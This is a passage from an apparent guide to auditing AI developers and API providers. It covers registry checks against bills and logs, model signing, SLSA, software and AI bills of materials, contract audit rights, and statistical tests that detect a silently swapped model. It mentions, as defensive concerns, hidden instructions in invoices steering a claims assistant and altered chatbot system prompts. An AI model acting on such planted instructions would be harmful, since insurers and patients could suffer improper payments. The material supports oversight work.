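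Storage logs can reveal models that the bills don't, such as one that staff downloaded from elsewhere, which would have used no training time at the company. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the auditor can search for very large files and try to match each one to a registered model. CSA also suggests comparisons with dataset access logs, training systems and deployment logs. It recommends checking a list of emergency changes against incident and customer complaint records.

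The auditor should also check the developer's computing bills. A PCAOB rule covers electronic information that a company receives from an outside source and gives to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from, and test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls over it work. For a computing bill, the auditor could watch an employee download it from the cloud company's website, or ask the cloud company to confirm the total directly. The auditor should also search the developer's payment records for other cloud accounts, since the developer may have accounts that the bill doesn't cover.

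These tests may miss a small fine-tuning run because it costs too little to stand out. If the developer owns its data centres, it receives no cloud bill, so the auditor would have to use the developer's own records of which jobs ran on which machines, which are easier for the developer to alter. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors can rule out significant deception only at the highest of their four levels, which isn't feasible yet. For now, checking bills and storage logs is more likely to find models that the company forgot than ones it hid.

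### Grading exceptions

An exception is a result that doesn't match the claim, such as a release with no security test report. Auditors need to find out how it happened before deciding how serious it is. If the company ran the test but nobody filed the report, the problem is poor record-keeping, and the testing system should still have the original dated results. If an engineer skipped the test to meet a deadline, the control failed on that occasion. If anyone can release a model without a test, the company doesn't really have a control, even if most engineers run the tests anyway.

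The auditor should also ask what harm the exception could have caused. An untested version that ten employees used for a day is less worrying than one that answered patients' questions for a month. In the second case, the company should test the version now and search its logs for signs of an attack.

A backdated or altered document is more serious than a missing one. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who has reason to doubt a document must change or extend the planned work and consider how the doubt affects the rest of the audit. An auditor examining an AI developer might recheck everything that came from the same person or system.

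Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. When a company produces a missing test report at this stage, the auditor should accept it only if the testing system's records show that the test took place before the release. If the company fixes a real failure during the audit, the audit report should include the failure and the fix, because the customer needs to know how the company operated during the period the audit covers.

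### Handling confidential evidence

Much of this evidence would help an attacker, so the company will want to control who sees it. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Those terms can determine how much an outside reader learns from the audit.

A reading room lets auditors see original documents on the company's premises without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information this way with only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The drawback is that other experts can't check the auditor's judgement against the documents. The auditor can reduce this problem by recording each document's title, version and date, and its hash if the company allows it, so that a later auditor could ask for the same evidence.

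The company can publish a report with sensitive passages redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the board, executives and sometimes regulators. A hospital reading the published version can't tell whether a redaction hides a server's address or the worst finding in the report. The auditor should have the final say on what the company removes, and should label each redaction with its subject and the grade of any exception it covers.

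A nondisclosure agreement can prevent the auditor from publicly correcting a company that advertises a "clean audit" after the auditor found three serious exceptions. The parties should therefore agree at the start on facts that the auditor may always publish. These might include the audit's scope, the number of records tested, the number and grade of exceptions, and any evidence the company refused to provide.

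Some material may be too sensitive to share even in a reading room. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditor. A summary might leave out something important, so the auditor should ask to compare at least a few summaries with the originals. Privacy rules may also keep auditors away from customers' logs. For one check, on whether customers can remove sensitive data from logs, CSA lets the auditor either cite the company's policy and skip the review or examine a test system instead. The hospital should be able to tell from the report which option the auditor chose, because a test system contains no real patient data and may have different settings.

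With terms like these, the company could keep its documents private and still give the hospitals a useful paragraph, such as: "We checked a random sample of 59 of the 1,000 release records and found one release without a security test. It served customers for two days. We compared the model registry with computing bills and found four unregistered internal models. The company did not let us see who can copy their weights."

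## Using signed records and bills of materials

The hospitals' auditor worked mostly from logs that the AI company kept itself, and an employee with enough access could have edited many of them. Software developers can partly solve this problem with tools that create signed records as the work happens, so that a computer can later detect any change to them. This method works well for files that one company hands to another, but it is much less useful for a model that never leaves its provider's servers.

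### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string, calculated from a file, that changes whenever the file does. SHA-256, a widely used method for calculating one, always produces 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line note or a 140-gigabyte model. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file.

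A hash helps only if the recipient has the right one. An attacker who breaks into a download site can replace both the model and the hash listed beside it, and the two will still match.

A digital signature deals with this. The developer keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key and the file's hash to calculate the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash, but can't use the public key to sign anything.

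### One model file, from training to use

Suppose the triage supplier stops using the external API and instead runs a downloadable model on servers it rents. The model comes in 30 files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, describes a process that the model's developer and the supplier could follow:

1. When training ends, the developer calculates a hash for each of the 30 files and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest. With separate hashes, computers can process several files at once, and a customer that needs only some of the files can check just those.
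2. The developer signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole model.
3. The developer's training system creates a provenance record, which states how, where and from what the model was produced. It lists the training code, the datasets and any earlier model the developer started from. It also contains the new model's hash, so nobody can pass it off as the record of a different model. The developer signs this too.
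4. The developer uploads everything to a model hub, a website that distributes models. The supplier doesn't have to trust the hub, because a hub that altered the model could not sign the altered version as the developer.
5. The supplier checks that the signature is valid and comes from the developer it expected. It then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It should do this after the download and again just before loading the model, since someone could change a file in between.

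The coalition recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. Another signature at publication can show that the model went through the developer's approved release process. If the supplier later fine-tunes the model, the new files need their own hashes and signature.

This process meets several parts of the guidelines. NCSC asks for hashes or signatures of datasets and checkpoints as well as finished models. ETSI requires developers to have tools for authenticating their assets. The published hashes also satisfy ETSI's provision 5.2.4-1.2, which covers shared model components.

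That ETSI provision does not require a signature, so a developer could comply by listing the hashes on the same website as the files, where one intruder could replace both. Customers should also ask for a signature and a way to confirm the public key without relying on that website.

### in-toto and model signing

A checker's software can read these records automatically only if developers write them in a common format. The open-source project in-toto provides one. An in-toto attestation contains the name and hash of a file, a statement about that file, and a signature covering both. The statement might describe how a system built the file or how the file scored on a security test. In April 2025 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts in-toto, gave it "graduated" status, the foundation's highest maturity level.

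Attestations could expose a developer that fine-tunes a model after testing and releases the result under the old test report. If the testing system signs an attestation containing the hash of the version it tested, that hash will not match the hash of the released file.

The coalition words every such claim "as attested by identity A", so a customer learns who made the claim and can stop trusting that signer if the claim turns out to be false. But the coalition goes too far in writing that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a developer was careless, its signature makes it easier to prove that the model was its own.

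The main effort to sign models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its software for signing and verifying models of any format or size. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying specification. Developers can sign through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account, so they don't have to guard a private key for years. The person verifying the model enters the signer's expected identity, and the software checks the signature against it (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*).

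Some large distributors have adopted the specification. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it has built signing into Google's Kaggle, a site where data scientists share models and datasets. The Coalition for Secure AI noted in September 2025 that OpenSSF's software could sign models but did not yet support signed provenance records, which OpenSSF planned to add in a later release.

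These examples show that signing is practical for large companies, but they don't show how many customers verify what they download. A signature gives no protection unless someone checks it. The hospital could ask its supplier for the log entry from the last time its system verified the model, and ask what happens when verification fails. The system should refuse to load the model in that case.

### SLSA and its levels

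Some provenance records are much easier to forge than others, and so prove less. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades them. NCSC recommends it in the 2023 guidelines for tracking attestations. Developers can also use it to measure their progress towards NIST's Secure Software Development Framework.

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has separate tracks for different parts of the work. The *Build* page sets out the levels for the build step, which turns source code into a finished program.

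| Build level | What the developer must have | What it proves | How hard it is to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Not applicable |
| 1 | A record of who built the software, how and from what; it may be incomplete or unsigned | Enough to catch honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong code | Trivial |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build platform creates and signs | That nobody changed the software after the build | Takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
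| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Strong evidence that nobody tampered with the software during the build either | Beyond most attackers |

Version 1.2 also introduced a Source track, which grades how well a developer controls changes to its code. Level 2 covers the history of changes, and Level 3 covers technical controls that the developer enforces continuously. A further SLSA track, still in draft, is meant to detect tampering with the build environment.

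A supplier's claim to be "SLSA compliant" may therefore mean very little. A buyer should ask for the track, the level and the product, then ask to see a provenance record for the version it uses. SLSA suggests that buyers can also write a requirement into the contract or ask for certification by an outside auditor.

The level applies to the software itself, not its components. The triage supplier could reach Build Level 3 for its own code while using a model with no provenance. No level shows that the programmers wrote good code or that the company is honest.

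Training can be treated as a kind of build, with the training code, data and starting weights as its inputs. SLSA's levels were written for ordinary software, so a checker has to work out what a claimed level means for a training system. The most useful question comes from Level 3 and is whether the researchers who run the training could also get the key that signs the record, since they could then sign a false one.

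### Software bills of materials

A provenance record describes how a developer built a product, and a bill of materials lists what is in it. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risk, treats delivering each one as a separate control under *G.1 Perform compliance*, so a buyer who receives one still needs to ask for the other.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. A hospital with an SBOM for each of its products can search them all for that component in minutes. Without them, it has to write to every supplier and wait for replies.

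CISA and 17 partner organisations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on 29 July 2026, replacing a 2021 text. The new version has 17 data fields, ten of them new. Eight fields describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, hash, the method used to calculate that hash, and its relationship to other components. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the author's signature, the date of the last change and the tool that produced it.

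The 2021 text asked only for top-level components. CISA now wants every component, including the components of components, so that customers can conclude a product is unaffected by a flaw if the flawed component isn't listed. When information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. A checker can press for withheld information but may need to look elsewhere for what the author never knew.

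A signature on an SBOM shows who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is accurate or complete. CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to find components the list omits. An auditor could run such a tool on the triage software and ask the supplier to explain every difference.

Online services need a different approach because customers never install a fixed version, so only the running system matters to them. In M-26-05, Vought told federal agencies that require SBOMs for cloud platforms to ask for one covering the "runtime production environment", the software actually running and serving customers. He gave no reason, but a list made from the source code can leave out software that the operator adds later, and the service may have changed several times since the list was made.

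CISA suggests that a provider could offer SBOM snapshots through an API instead of sending a new SBOM after every change. A hospital could request a snapshot every month and after any security incident. Vought's memorandum refers agencies to CISA's 2025 draft, so an agency that copies the reference into a contract should update it to the July 2026 version.

The triage supplier can list the model only as an outside service, because the model runs in the AI company's production environment. Even a perfect list of the supplier's running software would therefore leave out most of what matters about the model.

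### Bills of materials for AI

CISA's fields don't cover training data or how a developer trained a model. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which CISA and NCSC take part, published a supplementary list for AI with 50 elements in seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance. None of the elements is mandatory, and the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

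If the triage supplier goes back to the external API, it could fill in some of the elements easily and others hardly at all:

| Element | What the triage supplier could enter |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | The name and version that the AI company gives, or "unknown" if it gives no version |
| Model hash value | "Unknown", because the supplier has no file |
| Model training properties | A link to the AI company's published documentation |
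| Dataset provenance | "Unknown", unless the AI company discloses it |
| System data flow | Patients' descriptions of their symptoms go to the AI company's API, and the answers come back |
| System data usage | Whether the AI company keeps the descriptions or uses them to improve its models |
| Security controls | The supplier's own defences against prompt injection, and whatever the AI company has described |

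The hospital would still learn from the completed bill where its patients' data goes, and it could ask the AI company about the entries marked "unknown".

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, doubt that the G7's list can serve as a minimum, because it is optional and some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. They propose starting with a shorter list that includes a model's name, version, hash, licence, supplier and origin. They also acknowledge that many of the largest model makers treat their training data as a trade secret. They suggest keeping fields that are hard to fill in and marking the gaps, so that customers can see what is missing.

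They also suggest that a buyer could, without waiting for an agreed format, require the supplier to know what is in its product and answer specific questions about it. If researchers found that an attacker had poisoned a popular dataset, the hospital could ask whether the model's developer had trained on it. The AI company could answer yes or no without revealing the rest of its data. The contract should state how quickly the company must answer and, because the hospital would be relying on the company's word, what happens if the answer is false.

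Friedman and Leiserson describe practical use of AI bills of materials as "nascent", though they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally. Their figures are mostly for ordinary SBOMs. One tracker listed 88 related standards and regulations in June 2026, and a 2024 CISA showcase drew sign-ups for more than 24 tools. These figures measure interest in SBOMs, but not what share of the bills customers receive are complete or correct, which would be more useful to a buyer.

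### What a valid record leaves open

The SolarWinds attack is the best-known example of a valid signature on a dangerous file. Intruders inserted malicious code while the company's systems were building a software update, and the company then signed it. Customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong, because nobody had changed the file since SolarWinds signed it.

The same thing could happen to a model. If an attacker poisons the training data, the developer will calculate a correct hash for a corrupted model and sign it in good faith. A developer that skipped its security tests can also produce a valid signature. So can anyone who steals the private key, which is why NCSC stresses good key management. A checker should ask who can use the key and how the developer would withdraw it after a theft.

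A provenance record should help with some of these problems because it lists the data and the process. For ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check the record by rebuilding the program from the same source code. If the new file has the same hash, the record is very likely true.

Repeating a large model's training rarely reproduces the same hash. Training consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications on rounded numbers, and their order affects the rounding. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. When thousands of chips share the work, their results may arrive in a different order each time. The second model may behave almost exactly like the first, but one different digit in one weight changes the hash. Repeating the training would also cost roughly as much as the original run.

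Evidence of a model's provenance therefore often comes from the developer's own record. An auditor with access to the training system could test part of that record by choosing two saved checkpoints, repeating the training between them and comparing the result with the second checkpoint. The developer and the auditor would have to agree beforehand on how close the two must be. The auditor could also compare the record with computing bills and dataset access logs, as for a model registry.

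A customer of an external API, such as the triage supplier, has no model file to hash. Even if the AI company published a signed hash for every version of its model, the supplier couldn't tell whether the file with that hash had produced the answers its patients were reading.

The hashes are still worth requesting. The AI company could give the supplier a signed, dated statement of the hash of each version it puts into service. An auditor who gained access a year later could compare those hashes with the company's stored models and deployment logs, and would notice a mismatch if the company had substituted a different model for the one it named.

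## Assessing the company behind a hosted model or API

Larkfield, which sells the claims assistant to insurers, never receives the model file, so it can't check the file's hash. It can test the model through the API, read whatever the provider shares, and ask the provider to give an auditor access. How much it needs from the provider depends on who runs the model.

### Three ways to run a model

A developer can run a model it trained, run someone else's model on rented servers, or call an external API. The table shows who holds the evidence in each case.

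| | Runs its own model | Runs someone else's model on rented servers | Calls an external API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | The developer has a copy; the model's maker has the original | The model provider |
| Logs | The developer | The developer, plus the cloud company's records of its machines | The developer logs what it sends and receives; the provider logs what happens to the model |
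| Training records | The developer | The model's maker | The model provider |
| Update schedule | The developer | The developer, though it depends on the maker for new versions | The model provider, except where it offers fixed versions |

When a developer runs its own model, an auditor can trace nearly every claim to a record inside one company.

A developer that downloads a model can verify the files, keep using the same version and log every request. It still has to rely on the model's maker for the training history, and it takes over security work that an API customer leaves to the provider. A firm with 12 engineers may patch its servers more slowly and monitor them less closely than a large model provider would. Moving from an API to a downloaded model therefore gives a checker more evidence but may weaken security.

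When a company uses an external API, it and the provider each hold part of the evidence. Larkfield can use its own logs to check exactly what it sent about an accident and what recommendation came back, but it needs the provider's logs to check whether a provider employee read the request or replaced the model an hour later.

A builder can also buy access to a model through a cloud platform, which puts a third company between the builder and the model's developer. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* warns customers who do this that the platform's terms govern their use, so the relevant contract is the platform's rather than Anthropic's.

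### What the guidelines ask of the builder

Besides the due diligence that ETSI requires under provision 5.1.2-7, Larkfield should obtain assurance under provision 5.1.3-3 that the provider can deal with the risks it is responsible for. Larkfield should mark each risk in its own threat model that only the provider can reduce, such as theft of the weights or a leak of stored invoices, and look for evidence on each one rather than rely on a general finding that the provider takes security seriously.

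Under provision 5.2.2-6, a builder's contracts with cloud operators should support the standard's infrastructure requirements, which include access control, API protection, and plans for incidents and recovery. ETSI doesn't define "cloud operator", but a company that serves a model from its own servers does much the same job, so it is safer to apply the provision to model providers too. For example, if Larkfield's incident plan starts with a warning from the provider, Larkfield needs a contract that requires the provider to send one.

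Other requests reduce how much the builder depends on the provider. NCSC asks builders to control what data they send to external APIs, for example by making users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. Larkfield could also remove names, policy numbers and bank details from each invoice before sending it to the model. A tester can check this by submitting an invented invoice and reading the API request that Larkfield's servers send.

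NCSC also wants builders to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, and ETSI requires them to give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Larkfield's assistant is only meant to recommend payments, but if its account in the payment system can also issue them, a single instruction hidden in an invoice might be enough to trigger an improper payment. A checker should look up the account's actual permissions, because the product's screens show only what Larkfield intended.

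For critical systems, NCSC expects builders to be ready to switch if a supplier fails to meet their security criteria. Besides contracting with a second provider, Larkfield has to run its security tests on the alternative model before insurers need it, because another model may respond differently to the same prompt or attack. The alternative could also be manual, with the insurer's staff handling claims unaided for a few days.

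ETSI requires a System Operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the justification with its users. Having no other supplier can justify the choice. The insurer should ask for the written justification, because Larkfield can produce it without the provider's help.

Larkfield must also tell users before it updates a model, which is harder to do alone because it can't warn them of a change the provider hasn't announced. ETSI requires the provider to announce security updates but sets no notice period. It only recommends that the provider help Larkfield prepare for updates, for instance through previews or a versioned API, which lets customers choose a named version. Larkfield should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one.

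### Reading the provider's report

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) describes the basic procedure. The customer obtains the provider's audit report, looks for gaps that matter to its own use, raises them with the provider, and follows up on critical findings until the provider has fixed them.

Larkfield's provider had refused to share its audit report. Suppose it now sends Larkfield a SOC 2 type 2 report under a confidentiality agreement.

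Larkfield first checks that the report covers the service it buys, in the region where the provider handles its data. This is easy to get wrong. The welcome text on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes it as the portal for ChatGPT services, so an API customer should check that the report names the API. Anthropic lists the certificates for its commercial products, including the API, and refers users of its consumer products to another page. In its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google promises certificates and SOC reports only for the services on a published list.

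Larkfield's report covers the 12 months to 30 June 2026, so by December it does not cover the last five months. For its Azure cloud, Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* describes "bridge letters" that each cover the previous quarter. The company issues these letters itself, so they are closer to a self-attestation than to an audit.

Larkfield then reads the auditor's opinion and the exceptions. Schellman, an audit firm, suggests asking whether the opinion was unqualified, meaning the auditor had no major reservations, and whether any exception affects the reader's own service. The opinion in Larkfield's report is unqualified, but the auditor found that two of 25 former employees kept their access for more than a week after leaving. Larkfield should ask what those two people could reach, because access to stored invoices would matter far more than access to an office calendar.

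The report also lists controls that the provider expects its customers to operate. Accountants call these complementary user entity controls, and Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that the provider may need them to meet its own criteria. Google, for instance, makes customers responsible for protecting the credentials they use to reach its services. Larkfield finds that it is supposed to replace its API key regularly but has used the same one since launch. The provider's security can't make up for this, but Larkfield can replace the key the same day.

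The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells auditors to check that a builder has sorted its controls into those it owns, those it inherits from suppliers and those it leaves to customers. Larkfield owns the filter that removes bank details, inherits the physical security of the provider's servers, and relies on the insurer to close the accounts of staff who leave. Larkfield needs a document for each inherited control showing that the supplier carries it out, because otherwise it is only assuming so.

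Finally, Larkfield searches the report for any mention of model weights and finds none, so claim 5, on who can copy the weights, remains inconclusive.

### Suppliers that a report leaves out

Larkfield's provider rents some of its servers from a cloud company. Accountants call such a supplier a subservice organisation, which a SOC report can present in two ways.

Under the carve-out method, the auditor doesn't examine the supplier's controls. The report must still describe the services the supplier performs and the types of controls the supplier is expected to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests controls at both companies and gives an opinion that covers both.

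The inclusive method gives readers more assurance, but Fieldguide's *Subservice Organizations* describes it as harder to carry out. The supplier has to cooperate with another company's auditor, and a large model provider has little reason to do this for a customer of Larkfield's size. A company can use both methods in one report, so Larkfield could include a small contractor that stores its logs and carve out the model provider.

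A carve-out is legitimate, but it leaves more work for the reader. If Larkfield's report carves out the provider, and the provider's report carves out the cloud company, an insurer has to read three reports and compare their assumptions to follow one invoice through the system. Larkfield's report might assume that the provider deletes invoices after 30 days, while the provider's report assumes that customers choose the deletion period. All three auditors could then give clean opinions even though nobody had set a deletion period.

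Even with a carve-out, the auditor tests how the company monitors its supplier. Fieldguide expects the company to read the supplier's report, evaluate the exceptions, deal with any gap between the periods covered, and document its conclusion. The insurer can ask Larkfield for that written conclusion.

Confidentiality terms may prevent Larkfield from passing on the provider's report, but some companies have found a way to share such reports. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for OpenAI lets readers see OpenAI's material once they accept OpenAI's confidentiality terms. Its similar *SOC 2 Report* page for Azure OpenAI has Microsoft's terms instead. The customer needs to know which company handles its data, because each report covers different controls.

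### What three large providers offer

Larkfield's provider is fictional, but real providers publish many of their standard terms. The table compares Google's addendum with OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). These parts of the contracts govern how a provider handles customers' personal data.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
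| Existing audit reports | May offer a summary in place of a customer audit, where the law permits | Reports or certificates on written request, where available | ISO 27001 certificates and yearly SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports for listed services |
| Customer's own audit | Only as far as data protection law requires; at most once a year | On written request, with an agreed scope; normally at most once in 12 months | Only if privacy law requires it, with an agreed scope; Google can object to the auditor |
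| Cost | The customer pays | The customer pays, usually including Anthropic's reasonable costs | The customer pays its auditor; Google may also charge a fee |
| Notice of a data breach | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours | Promptly and without undue delay |

Anthropic's audit right is the broadest of the three because it doesn't depend on what the law requires. Anthropic allows an additional audit within the 12 months if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator demands one.

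All three rights exist to check that the provider keeps the promises in its addendum, which mostly concern customers' data. An auditor using them could ask who can read Larkfield's invoices, but would have a weak basis for asking who can copy the model's weights, where the training data came from or whether the provider tested the latest model before release. A builder's "right to audit" can therefore exclude much of what the secure-development guidelines cover.

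The rights also belong to Larkfield, as the provider's customer, not to the insurer. Anthropic lets a customer appoint an outside auditor, so Larkfield could appoint one that the insurer trusts. But Anthropic restricts what customers may do with audit results, and OpenAI treats the results as its own confidential information. Larkfield should get permission to share the results before it pays for the audit.

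Standard terms would settle some of the insurer's five claims. For claim 4, the insurer wanted notice of an incident within 72 hours and had agreed that "promptly" would not be enough. Anthropic's 48-hour limit would meet that requirement for breaches of personal data, but the general wording from OpenAI and Google would not.

Claim 2 is about training on policyholders' data and deleting it within 30 days. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* rule out training on customers' content. The addendum requires deletion within 30 days, with exceptions, but the 30 days start when the contract ends, not when an invoice arrives. Larkfield would need a separate retention setting or clause.

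Customers can get some evidence from providers without auditing them. Anthropic will provide a summary of its latest penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into its systems. Under OpenAI's *Security Measures*, customers can request a summary of tests and ask whether the company has fixed the problems found. Google tells financial institutions that they can view its current certificates and audit reports at any time. Larkfield should request all this material before it considers auditing a provider itself.

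Under the commercial terms, a small customer can recover little if something goes wrong. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and generally limits its liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under terms like these, a customer that had paid $40,000 in that period and lost $2 million because of a failure at the provider could usually recover no more than $40,000.

Anthropic can also change these terms or end the contract with 30 days' notice, and it can suspend access sooner for reasons such as an attack on its services. Larkfield should therefore be able to switch suppliers within 30 days and use its manual fallback immediately.

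### What Larkfield can prove

The table sorts 12 requests from the guidelines by who can supply the evidence for Larkfield's assistant.

| Who can supply the evidence | Guideline request | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield alone | Model the threats | A dated threat model that covers hidden instructions in invoices |
| Larkfield alone | Limit the data sent out | A captured request with names and bank details removed |
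| Larkfield alone | Restrict what the AI can do | The assistant's permissions in the insurer's systems |
| Larkfield alone | Test the product before release | Dated results of attacks on the finished assistant |
| Larkfield alone | Log inputs and prompt changes | Entries that match a sample of real insurance claims |
| Larkfield alone | Prepare an alternative supplier | Results of a trial switch |
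| Larkfield, with the provider's documents | Tell users how their data is used | Terms on training, storage and the provider's own suppliers |
| Larkfield, with the provider's documents | Plan for incidents | A notification clause and a contact that Larkfield has tested |
| Larkfield, with the provider's documents | Prepare for model changes | Named versions and a notice period |
| An auditor inside the provider | Protect the weights | Access lists compared with access logs |
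| An auditor inside the provider | Record the sources of training data | A register traced to the files used in training |
| An auditor inside the provider | Test each model before release | Test results for the exact version in service |

Larkfield can supply the evidence for half of the list without anyone's permission, so it can't blame the provider's secrecy if that evidence is missing. These six requests also cover the risk most specific to its product, that a fraudulent invoice could manipulate the assistant.

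Public documents help only a little with the last three requests. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the transparency index, shows that OpenAI named its web crawler but did not disclose its main sources of publicly available training data. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes working with the US and UK AI safety institutes and the independent laboratories METR and Apollo. This is good evidence that outsiders have tested some of its models, but Larkfield needs evidence about the version it uses. Statistical tests through the API may show that a model has changed, but not what the provider did before releasing it.

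Another customer's auditor may already have examined access to the weights of the model Larkfield uses. Larkfield should therefore ask the provider for a report or confirmed summary on that access. This is a much smaller request than an audit, and other customers probably want the same document.

### Who should be responsible

NCSC and its partners want model providers to take responsibility for the security of downstream users. They also want providers to build in protections, make the safest settings the default, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge.

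The practical case for this is strong. Only the provider can restrict access to its weights or repair its training systems, and one repair protects every customer. If 1,000 builders each investigated the same provider, most would repeat the same work, and few would have the expertise to do it well.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) puts more weight on checking. Auditors should confirm that a customer has assessed its own settings and use of the service rather than relying solely on its provider's audits. They should also ask whether the customer has a right to assess the provider's suppliers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expressly grants that right in its addendum, although both accept some liability for what their suppliers do.

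The contracts give builders another reason to check a provider's security. Under Google's addendum, the customer agrees that the security on offer is appropriate to the risk to its data, and Anthropic has a similar clause. A builder that signs without checking therefore agrees that the security is appropriate without having assessed it. Since the provider's liability may be capped at a year's fees, the builder would also bear most of the cost if the security proved inadequate.

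The two views are compatible if the provider is responsible for securing the model and producing evidence, and the builder for checking that the evidence fits its product. ETSI supports part of this division by requiring an outside developer to tell System Operators how it will use, access and store data, and which security threats it can't resolve. Larkfield can cite both requirements when it asks for information, although the provider may not have agreed to follow the standard.

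NCSC is right that providers should fix problems in their models, but its view gives customers little help when a provider does not accept that responsibility. Until providers routinely share evidence about weights and training, customers have to verify what they can and treat the rest as an unresolved risk.

### Customers without bargaining power

Large buyers can sometimes change the terms. Anthropic has a version of its terms for US government purchases that adapts the publicity clause to federal procurement rules. Larkfield will more likely have to accept the standard contract or find another provider.

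A shared assessment could help, because one assessor examines the provider and many customers use the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry already works partly this way. But its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows only an ISO/IEC 42001 entry, dated 21 October 2025. Customers can see that the certificate exists, but they still have to ask for the evidence behind it.

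Customers could also pay for an audit together. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most limited kind of audit costs $300,000–600,000, so 20 insurers splitting the bill would pay $15,000–30,000 each. They would have to agree on one set of claims to check and persuade the provider to let them share the report. The provider might accept, since one audit is less disruptive than 20. The group should include access to the model's weights in the audit's scope from the start, because the standard audit rights probably don't cover it.

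A regulator or a large customer could make the same request on behalf of smaller customers. A cloud platform that resells the model may also have more influence with the provider than Larkfield does, but Larkfield would then have to check the platform's terms and reports as well.

If none of this works, Larkfield and the insurer can still reduce the harm a failure at the provider could cause. They could limit the assistant to claims under $1,000, remove all names, and have an employee read every invoice before approving a payment. If the insurer wants to use the assistant for larger claims, it can first require the missing report on the weights.

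## Testing from outside which model an API serves

Even if Larkfield's provider offers a fixed version of its model, the only sign that Larkfield is getting that version is the model name returned with each answer. If the provider changes the model but keeps the name, Larkfield won't know that it should repeat its security tests, as ETSI recommends after a major update.

Some unannounced changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks. In the same year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts three times, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update.

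### How a statistical test works

A customer can't inspect the model behind an API, but can compare the API's answers with answers from a source the customer trusts. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, the customer needs a set of answers from each source and a way to tell whether the sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to do this with text alone. Their test has five steps:

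1. Choose fixed prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect reference answers. If the model is public, the tester can run its own copy. They took about ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. Send the same prompts to the API with the same settings, and collect the same number of answers.
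4. Measure the gap between the two sets. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions where they have the same token. The gap is the average match within the reference set, plus the average match within the API set, minus twice the average match between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, it should be close to zero.
5. Find out how large a gap chance could produce. The tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, measures the gap again, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the tester reports a difference. An unchanged model then has at most about a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

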